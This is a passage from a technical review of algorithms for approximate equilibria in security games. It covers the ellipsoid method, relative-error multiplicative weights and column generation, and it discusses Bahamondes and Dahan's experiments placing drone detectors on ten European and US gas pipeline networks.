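The attacker's linear program finds the plan $\rho$ that maximises $v$ subject to $U(S,\rho)\ge v$ for every placement $S$. For a fixed guess of $v$, the ellipsoid method starts with an ellipsoid (a higher-dimensional oval) large enough to contain every plan that meets the constraints. It tests the plan at the centre. If that plan violates a constraint, all acceptable plans lie on one side of a cut through the centre, and the method draws a smaller ellipsoid around that half. It continues until a centre passes the test or the ellipsoid is too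 small to contain an acceptable plan. A binary search over $v$ finds the largest guess that succeeds.

This test is always correct with an exact oracle, but with an α-approximate one it can wrongly accept a plan $\rho$. It never wrongly rejects one, because if the oracle's placement $\hat S$ has a loss below $v$, the constraint for $\hat S$ is violated and the cut is valid. Otherwise the method accepts $\rho$, although another placement may have a loss below $v$. Even then, every placement has a loss of at least $v/\alpha$ against $\rho$.

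Suppose $V=0.2$ and $\alpha=1.5$. A guess of up to 0.2 succeeds, because acceptable plans exist and no cut removes them. A guess above 0.3 fails, because a best response to any plan loses at most 0.2, and the oracle's response loses at most 1.5 times as much. The search therefore ends at a guess between 0.2 and 0.3, up to the width of its last step. The accepted plan guarantees the attacker at least two thirds of that guess, and so at least $V/\alpha$.

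The defender's mixture comes from the placements whose cuts ruled out the next higher guess. Even if the defender uses only those placements, no attack plan can reach that guess. Solving the restricted master problem with them therefore gives a mixture that loses at most 0.3, or $\alpha V$ in general. The method needs no tolerance, and its running time is polynomial in the number of targets and the number of digits in the payoffs. Hellerstein and colleagues prove this for an attacker who picks one of $n$ strategies. With several attacks, the extra conditions on $\rho$ are easy to check directly, so the argument should carry over to the inspection game.

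The ellipsoid method is too slow for a gas network. In 964 dimensions, a cut through the centre reduces the ellipsoid's volume by only about 0.05%, so halving its width in every direction can take about 1.3 million cuts, each requiring a call to the oracle. Hellerstein and colleagues include the method only for its theoretical interest.

### Relative error and the box search game

Hellerstein and colleagues propose their own version of multiplicative weights for practical use. It guarantees that the defender's mixture loses at most $\alpha(1+\varepsilon)V$ and that the attacker's plan gains at least $V/(\alpha(1+\varepsilon))$, so the error is a percentage of the value instead of a fixed amount.

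To get this, the algorithm divides the losses in each round by $M$, the largest loss that any single attack can cause against the oracle's placement $S$. It then multiplies the weight of each attack $e$ by $1+\eta\,u(S,e)/M$. The defender's final mixture plays each placement with probability proportional to the sum of $1/M$ over the rounds in which the oracle returned it. The attacker plays the plan from the round in which the oracle's answer lost the most, instead of the average plan.

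In every round at least one attack reaches the maximum $M$, and its weight grows by the full factor $1+\eta$. The stopping rule limits how often this can happen to any one attack, so with $n$ attacks the number of rounds is of order $n\ln n/\varepsilon^2$, with a further factor α for the attacker's plan. Freund and Schapire's count contains only $\ln n$. The extra factor $n$ comes from requiring a relative error, and no algorithm of this kind can avoid it. Hellerstein and colleagues prove this with a game in which both players pick a number from 1 to $n$ and the loss is $n$ if the numbers match and 1 if they don't. For $n=100$ the value is 1.99. A defender who uses only ten of the numbers must pick one of them at least a tenth of the time, and an attacker who always picks that one causes a loss of at least 10.9.

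They tested the algorithm on a search game in which an item, such as an explosive device, is hidden in one of $n$ boxes, and opening box $j$ costs $c_j$. The searcher chooses an order and opens boxes until they find the item, and the hider wants the total cost to be high. There are $n!$ possible orders, but the searcher's best response is easy to compute. They open the boxes in decreasing order of the probability that the box contains the item divided by the cost of opening it.

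With two boxes that cost 1 and 3 to search, the hider should use them with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, in proportion to their costs. The searcher's expected cost is then the same for either order, $1/4\times1+3/4\times4=3.25$ starting with the first box and $3/4\times3+1/4\times4=3.25$ starting with the second. Hellerstein and colleagues could measure the true error because the exact solution is known for any number of boxes.

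They ran 40 random games with five or ten boxes and compared their algorithm with Freund and Schapire's, which needs a lower bound on the value to turn its additive error into a relative one. They tried both a simple bound and a more careful one. The table gives the average number of rounds for the games with costs from 1 to 10.

| Boxes and target error | Measure | Hellerstein and colleagues | Freund–Schapire, simple bound | Freund–Schapire, careful bound |
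|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 boxes, 5% | until the theory allows a stop | 16,933 | 28,553 | 11,723 |
| 5 boxes, 5% | until the error is small enough | 970 | 1,394 | 1,033 |
| 10 boxes, 100% | until the theory allows a stop | 104 | 1,290 | 219 |
| 10 boxes, 100% | until the error is small enough | 3 | 13 | 7 |

All the algorithms reached the target error in far fewer rounds than the theory requires, and this gap was larger than the differences between the algorithms. With ten boxes and a permitted error of 100%, the new algorithm stopped after 104 rounds, and its strategies were on average within 0.8% of the value for the hider and 4.2% for the searcher. Checking the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the value during the run can therefore save many rounds.

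These games are small enough for an ordinary linear program to solve immediately, since five boxes can be ordered in only 120 ways. The experiment also compares two multiplicative weights algorithms only with each other and leaves out column generation, the main alternative.

The same approach works for many search games where only an approximate oracle exists. If some boxes must be opened before others, finding the best order is NP-hard, but a fast method from scheduling theory finds an order within a factor of 2 of the best, which gives both players strategies within a factor of about 2 of optimal. If two items are hidden instead of one, nobody knows how hard it is to compute a best response, even when the boxes can be opened in any order.

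### Comparing the algorithms

Bahamondes and Dahan note that the weights algorithm of Hellerstein and colleagues does not apply directly to their game, because it needs one player to have few pure strategies. It applies if the attacker makes a single attack, and $n$ in its count is then the number of targets.

| | Column generation | Multiplicative weights on marginals | Ellipsoid method | Weights with relative error |
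|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's worst-case loss | $\alpha V+\varepsilon$ | $\alpha V+\varepsilon$ | $\alpha V$ | $\alpha(1+\varepsilon)V$ |
| Limit on rounds | the number of placements | $4r_A^2\ell/\varepsilon^2$ | polynomial, but huge in practice | of order $n\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Placements in the mixture | at most $m+1$ | up to one per round | at most $m+1$ | up to one per round |
| Is $\varepsilon=0$ possible? | yes | no | yes | no |

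The limit of $m+1$ holds when the final linear program returns a basic solution. In Bahamondes and Dahan's runs on the French grid, exact column generation mixed over 91 placements, column generation with greedy oracles over 123 to 146, and multiplicative weights over about 6,000. The difference matters to a gas company because it has to prepare crews and drones for every placement in the mix.

Klein and Young, in *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms*, give a lower bound on the number of oracle calls for any method that learns about the defender's options only by asking for exact or approximate best responses. Each call reveals one placement, or pure strategy, so a method needs at least as many calls as its final mixture has strategies. To bound that number, they use a payoff matrix of random zeros and ones, where each entry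 is 1 with a small probability $p$. The game's value is close to $p$. A mixture of only a few columns does badly on this matrix because, by chance, some rows have too many ones in those columns, and the opponent plays those rows. With $m$ rows, getting within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the value takes on the order of $\ln m/(p\varepsilon^2)$ columns.

The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the multiplicative weights count is therefore not just a weakness of the proof. But the lower bound holds only while its value is below roughly $\sqrt m$ and the number of columns. For 964 targets, $\sqrt m$ is about 31, so the theorem does not rule out a method that needs far fewer than 6,700 rounds on such a network.

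The defender can also shorten the list afterwards by solving one restricted master problem over all the placements that multiplicative weights collects, with about 6,000 columns and 965 constraints. The solution loses no more than the averaged mixture, because that mixture is one of the options, and a basic solution uses at most 965 placements. Solving this problem also gives a new attack plan, from which column generation can continue.

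## What the experiments on gas networks show

In theory, column generation with a greedy oracle can end far from the equilibrium, and multiplicative weights can need thousands of rounds. Bahamondes and Dahan tested both on the natural gas networks of five European countries and five US states. Bahamondes Pizarro's December 2024 thesis is the latest full account of these tests, and its numbers match those in the paper.

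### Ten networks built by one recipe

The maps of the European networks come from the SciGRID_gas database, and the maps of the American networks come from infrastructure data kept by the US Department of Homeland Security. Compressor stations and processing plants are the detector locations, and pipelines are the targets. Each detector is a drone with an infrared camera that patrols around its station and monitors every pipeline that comes within 50 km of it. Bahamondes and Dahan drew each location's detection probability at random, uniformly between 0.5 and 1.

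The 50 km rule favours the defender because a long pipeline counts as monitored from end to end even if only its last few kilometres lie inside the circle. A leak 200 km away is therefore as easy to detect as one next to the station. The detection probabilities are also random, so they don't reflect geographic effects such as a windy coast where all the drones do badly.

The attacker can hit 2% of the pipelines, rounded up. The defender gets the smallest number of detectors that can monitor 80% of the pipelines at once. For the large German and French networks, Bahamondes and Dahan lowered this share to 70% and 57%. They then solved each game exactly by column generation, with a mixed-integer program as the oracle:

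| Network | Locations | Pipelines | Detectors | Attacks | Value $V$ | Share undetected | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 103 | 116 | 13 | 3 | 1.68 | 56% | 1.56 |
| California | 51 | 616 | 9 | 13 | 9.54 | 73% | 2.77 |
| New York | 47 | 1,731 | 7 | 35 | 27.07 | 77% | 8.95 |
| Louisiana | 196 | 2,680 | 11 | 54 | 39.67 | 73% | 209.16 |
| Poland | 256 | 309 | 16 | 7 | 4.31 | 62% | 465.81 |
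| Oklahoma | 642 | 3,237 | 12 | 65 | 46.68 | 72% | 2,759.92 |
| Texas | 304 | 6,762 | 30 | 136 | 106.32 | 78% | 4,826.02 |
| Italy | 302 | 349 | 21 | 7 | 4.01 | 57% | 9,600.55 |
| France | 828 | 964 | 25 | 20 | 15.16 | 76% | 15,644.50 |
| Germany | 638 | 866 | 23 | 18 | 12.85 | 71% | 22,568.95 |

On every network, most attacks get through even with the best possible defence. In New York, seven detectors can monitor 80% of the pipelines at once, but the attacker needs only 35 targets out of 1,731 and can choose the ones that are hardest to protect.

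### What makes the exact method slow

The exact runs took from 1.56 seconds for Great Britain to a little over six hours for Germany, on a laptop processor with the commercial solver Gurobi. A gas company that revises its inspection plan once a year could wait six hours.

Bahamondes and Dahan found that the number of locations affects running time more than the number of pipelines does. The New York network has 1,731 pipelines but only 47 locations, and took nine seconds to solve. The Polish network has 309 pipelines and 256 locations, and took nearly eight minutes.

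The size of the pricing program is a poor predictor of running time. The Texas and Italy networks have almost the same number of locations, and the program has about 2.1 million variables for Texas and 105,000 for Italy, but Italy took twice as long.

Overlap between the monitoring areas probably explains part of this. A crude measure of overlap is the total area of the 50 km circles divided by the area of the country or state. This ratio is about 1 in California, 3 in New York and Texas, 4 in Great Britain, 6 in Poland, 8 in Italy, 11 in Louisiana, 12 in France, 14 in Germany and 28 in Oklahoma. Where many circles overlap, many placements are almost equally good, and branch and bound has to rule them all out.

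The number of detectors matters too. Oklahoma has the most overlap and about as many locations as Germany, but it has 12 detectors to Germany's 23 and was solved in an eighth of the time. Bahamondes and Dahan suspect that both factors play a part. They do not report the number of rounds or the time per pricing problem, so it is unclear whether the slow networks need more columns or only have harder pricing problems.

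### Errors and times with greedy oracles

Bahamondes and Dahan then ran column generation and multiplicative weights on the same ten games, each with forward greedy and with reverse greedy as the oracle. The tolerance was $\varepsilon=0.001m$ for $m$ pipelines, or about 5% of the attacker's budget. The errors below are the percentages by which the worst-case loss of the final mixture exceeds $V$:

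| Network | Column generation, forward | Column generation, reverse | Multiplicative weights, forward | Multiplicative weights, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 0.00 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 2.18 |
| California | 0.39 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.98 |
| New York | 0.32 | 0.67 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| Louisiana | 0.79 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 1.75 |
| Poland | 0.82 | 4.14 | 1.27 | 5.36 |
| Oklahoma | 0.90 | 2.31 | 0.72 | 3.70 |
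| Texas | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| Italy | 1.44 | 4.91 | 1.26 | 6.60 |
| France | 1.02 | 2.36 | 1.05 | 3.82 |
| Germany | 0.93 | 3.07 | 1.16 | 4.08 |

The times, in seconds, were:

| Network | Exact | Column generation, forward | Column generation, reverse | Multiplicative weights, forward | Multiplicative weights, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 1.56 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 3.05 | 8.64 |
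| California | 2.77 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9.69 | 15.33 |
| New York | 8.95 | 3.45 | 4.31 | 24.33 | 38.58 |
| Louisiana | 209.16 | 32.89 | 37.28 | 58.16 | 331.95 |
| Poland | 465.81 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 12.08 | 50.97 |
| Oklahoma | 2,759.92 | 91.27 | 111.22 | 137.95 | 1,833.34 |
| Texas | 4,826.02 | 508.13 | 478.30 | 148.08 | 358.38 |
| Italy | 9,600.55 | 2.58 | 2.72 | 18.64 | 64.39 |
| France | 15,644.50 | 39.86 | 34.48 | 48.56 | 341.25 |
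| Germany | 22,568.95 | 23.55 | 18.81 | 40.50 | 265.31 |

On the German network, column generation with forward greedy took 23.55 seconds instead of six hours, and its mixture let through 0.93% more attacks than the equilibrium, or about 0.12 attacks out of 18. On the five networks where the exact method took more than 1,000 seconds, the four approximate methods cut the time by 94.2% on average.

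The speedup varies a lot between networks. Column generation with forward greedy was about 3,700 times as fast as the exact method on Italy, but less than ten times as fast on Texas. Texas has by far the most pipelines, which slows down every evaluation of the loss and every restricted master problem, and a faster oracle doesn't speed up the master problems. Multiplicative weights with forward greedy has no master problem, and on Texas it was more than three times as fast as column generation with forward greedy.

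Part of the speed-up comes from the tolerance rather than the oracle, because the tolerance let greedy column generation skip the slow final rounds that the exact runs had to complete. Bahamondes and Dahan do not report a run with the exact oracle and the same tolerance, which would have separated the two effects.

On these networks, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is between 6% and 9% of $V$, but the forward greedy methods came within 1.5% of $V$ every time, much closer to the equilibrium than the stopping rule alone guarantees.

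### Small percentages of a large number

These errors are larger than they look because many attacks succeed whatever the defender does. On the Texas network, 136 attacks succeed instead of 106.32 if the defender uses no drones, an error of only 28%. Using no drones gives an error of 32% for France and 79% for Great Britain, the highest of the ten networks.

Measuring the error against detected attacks is a stricter test. The French equilibrium detects 4.84 of the 20 attacks. An error of 1.02% lets about 0.15 more attacks through, or 3.2% of what the defender could have detected. This is the worst result for column generation with forward greedy on any of the networks. By the same measure, column generation with reverse greedy misses as much as 7.7% of the possible detections (Germany), and multiplicative weights with reverse greedy as much as 12% (France).

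The ranking stays the same and forward greedy still does very well, but the paper's description of the worst reverse greedy result as "within 6.6% of optimality" is flattering.

### Why forward greedy wins

Forward greedy beat reverse greedy on all ten networks, with both column generation and multiplicative weights. With column generation, forward greedy's largest error was 1.44%, compared with 4.91% for reverse greedy. Bahamondes and Dahan find this interesting because forward greedy has the weaker theoretical guarantee.

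The bound is weaker when the best placement detects nearly everything, which is not the case here. For Germany, forward greedy's bound limits the final loss to 15.6 undetected attacks out of 18, even with the worst possible curvature. The actual loss was 12.97, so the bound is loose, but it proves that the mixture detects some attacks.

Reverse greedy's factor of $1/(1-c)$ almost certainly gives no useful bound on these networks. A useful factor has to be below 1.79 for Great Britain and lower still for the other nine networks, because otherwise the bound exceeds the loss with no detectors. Every detector here catches an attack with probability at least 0.5. If all the attacked pipelines that one location can monitor can also be monitored from other locations, a detector there loses at least half its benefit when all the others are in place. The curvature $c$ is then at least 0.5 and the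 factor at least 2. With 50 km circles, such a location almost certainly exists.

The bound that Bahamondes and Dahan derive from the highest detection probability is far worse. The highest of 828 random draws between 0.5 and 1 is typically about 0.9994. If no pipeline on the French network had more than two possible monitors, the factor would be about 1,700, even with the smaller exponent $d-1$. If some pipeline has ten, as is likely given the amount of overlap, the factor is about $10^{29}$. A single drone with a detection probability close to 1, anywhere in the country, makes the bound very loose but hardly affects how well reverse greedy works.

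Reverse greedy chooses worse placements, plausibly because it makes nearly all of its 803 removals on the French network while there are many more detectors than there will be at the end. Almost every detector then looks redundant, and the differences between them are tiny. Forward greedy makes its 25 decisions with at most 24 detectors in the network, which is close to the conditions in the final placement.

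If this is right, reverse greedy should do worst where the circles overlap most, and broadly it does. In California, New York, Texas and Great Britain, which have the least overlap, switching column generation from forward to reverse greedy loses at most 1.7% of the possible detections. In Poland, Italy, France, Germany and Oklahoma it loses between 3.6% and 5.4%. Louisiana is an exception, with a lot of overlap but a loss of 1.7%. Ten networks with the same radius and budget rule aren't enough to settle the question, and varying the radius on a single network would be a better test.

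Column generation with reverse greedy was also about as fast as with forward greedy, although each call to reverse greedy evaluates about 17 times as many candidates on the French grid. In multiplicative weights, where the number of rounds is fixed in advance, reverse greedy took seven times as long on that network. Column generation with reverse greedy probably runs for fewer rounds, because a worse oracle stops finding improving columns sooner. That would explain both the similar running times and the larger errors.

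The algorithm matters less than the oracle. With forward greedy, column generation had the smaller error on eight of the ten networks, and multiplicative weights had the smaller error on the other two, Oklahoma and Italy. With reverse greedy, column generation had the smaller error on all ten. Column generation's advantage makes sense because its linear program can assign zero probability to a poor placement, while multiplicative weights keeps every placement the oracle returned.

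### The French network with more detectors

Bahamondes and Dahan also varied the number of detectors on the French network while keeping the attacker's budget at 20. They could compute the exact value with up to 24 detectors. All four errors grew as they added detectors, but those of the two forward greedy methods stayed below 1.1%. Bahamondes and Dahan attribute the growth to the difficulty of coordinating more detectors one at a time. Part of the growth also comes from $V$ falling as the defence improves, which makes the same number of extra attacks a larger percentage of $V$.

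The time for exact column generation rose steeply with the number of detectors. *A Network Monitoring Game with Heterogeneous Component Criticality Levels* (2019) reports that column generation also became slow as the number of sensors grew in a related game on water networks, where components differ in importance. The method still found an equilibrium for networks of several hundred nodes. A limited number of rounds improved the starting strategy considerably, so a defender in that game could stop early and keep most of the benefit.

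With few detectors, greedy column generation was the fastest method. At 25 detectors, it took 39.86 seconds with forward greedy, against 48.56 for multiplicative weights. Column generation kept getting slower between 30 and 100 detectors. Multiplicative weights hardly slowed down as detectors were added, because its number of rounds does not depend on the number of detectors. The only extra work is in the oracle, which has more detectors to place. At 100 detectors, multiplicative weights with forward greedy was up to ten times as fast as the other three methods. Bahamondes and Dahan recommend it for large numbers of detectors.

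That recommendation depends on the tolerance. With a tenth of the tolerance, multiplicative weights would take about 80 minutes at 25 detectors instead of 48.56 seconds. Column generation's running time does not grow at a fixed rate as the tolerance shrinks, so multiplicative weights would probably become faster only at a much larger number of detectors.

We don't know how good the solutions are beyond 25 detectors, because the exact method was too slow to compute $V$. Bahamondes and Dahan could only compare the four approximate methods with each other. The mixtures let through between 3 and 15 of the 20 attacks, and those from forward greedy were again better than those from reverse greedy. But the errors were already growing as the number of detectors approached 25, and the theoretical bounds are less useful beyond that point. For example, if $V$ were 5, forward greedy's bound would be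 about 11.5.

A lower bound on $V$ would have narrowed this down, and it may take less time to compute than an exact solution. The exact run with 25 detectors took 15,645 seconds and produced a mixed strategy over 91 placements. If each call to the exact oracle added one placement, a call took less than three minutes on average. One such call at the end of a greedy run would certify the error, and with 100 detectors the call would give a valid bound even if it did not finish.

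### How many placements the company has to run

On the French network, the exact method produced 91 placements, greedy column generation 123 to 146, and multiplicative weights about 6,000. That is roughly one per round for multiplicative weights, so the oracle almost never returned the same placement twice. The paper reports 91 for every exact run on this network, although one would expect the number to change with the number of detectors.

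Each placement is a plan for up to 25 stations, with drones, pilots and permits. A company that draws one placement a day from a list of 91 will use most of them within a year, so its crews can learn them. With 6,000 equally likely placements, using each one even once would take more than 16 years. This matters a great deal if every plan needs its own preparation, but it may not if the drones are easy to move and a plan is just a list of addresses.

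A short list makes the day's placement easier to identify from a few sightings. The inspection game leaves this out because its attacker never sees the day's draw. Someone who notices a drone at one compressor station in the morning can rule out every placement that doesn't use that station. With 91 placements, two or three sightings might be enough to identify the whole plan, whereas with 6,000 they would reveal much less.

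Bahamondes and Dahan do not report trying to shorten the list of 6,000 with a final linear program. This would cut the list to at most 965 and might also reduce the error, since the program could drop the poor placements from the early rounds.
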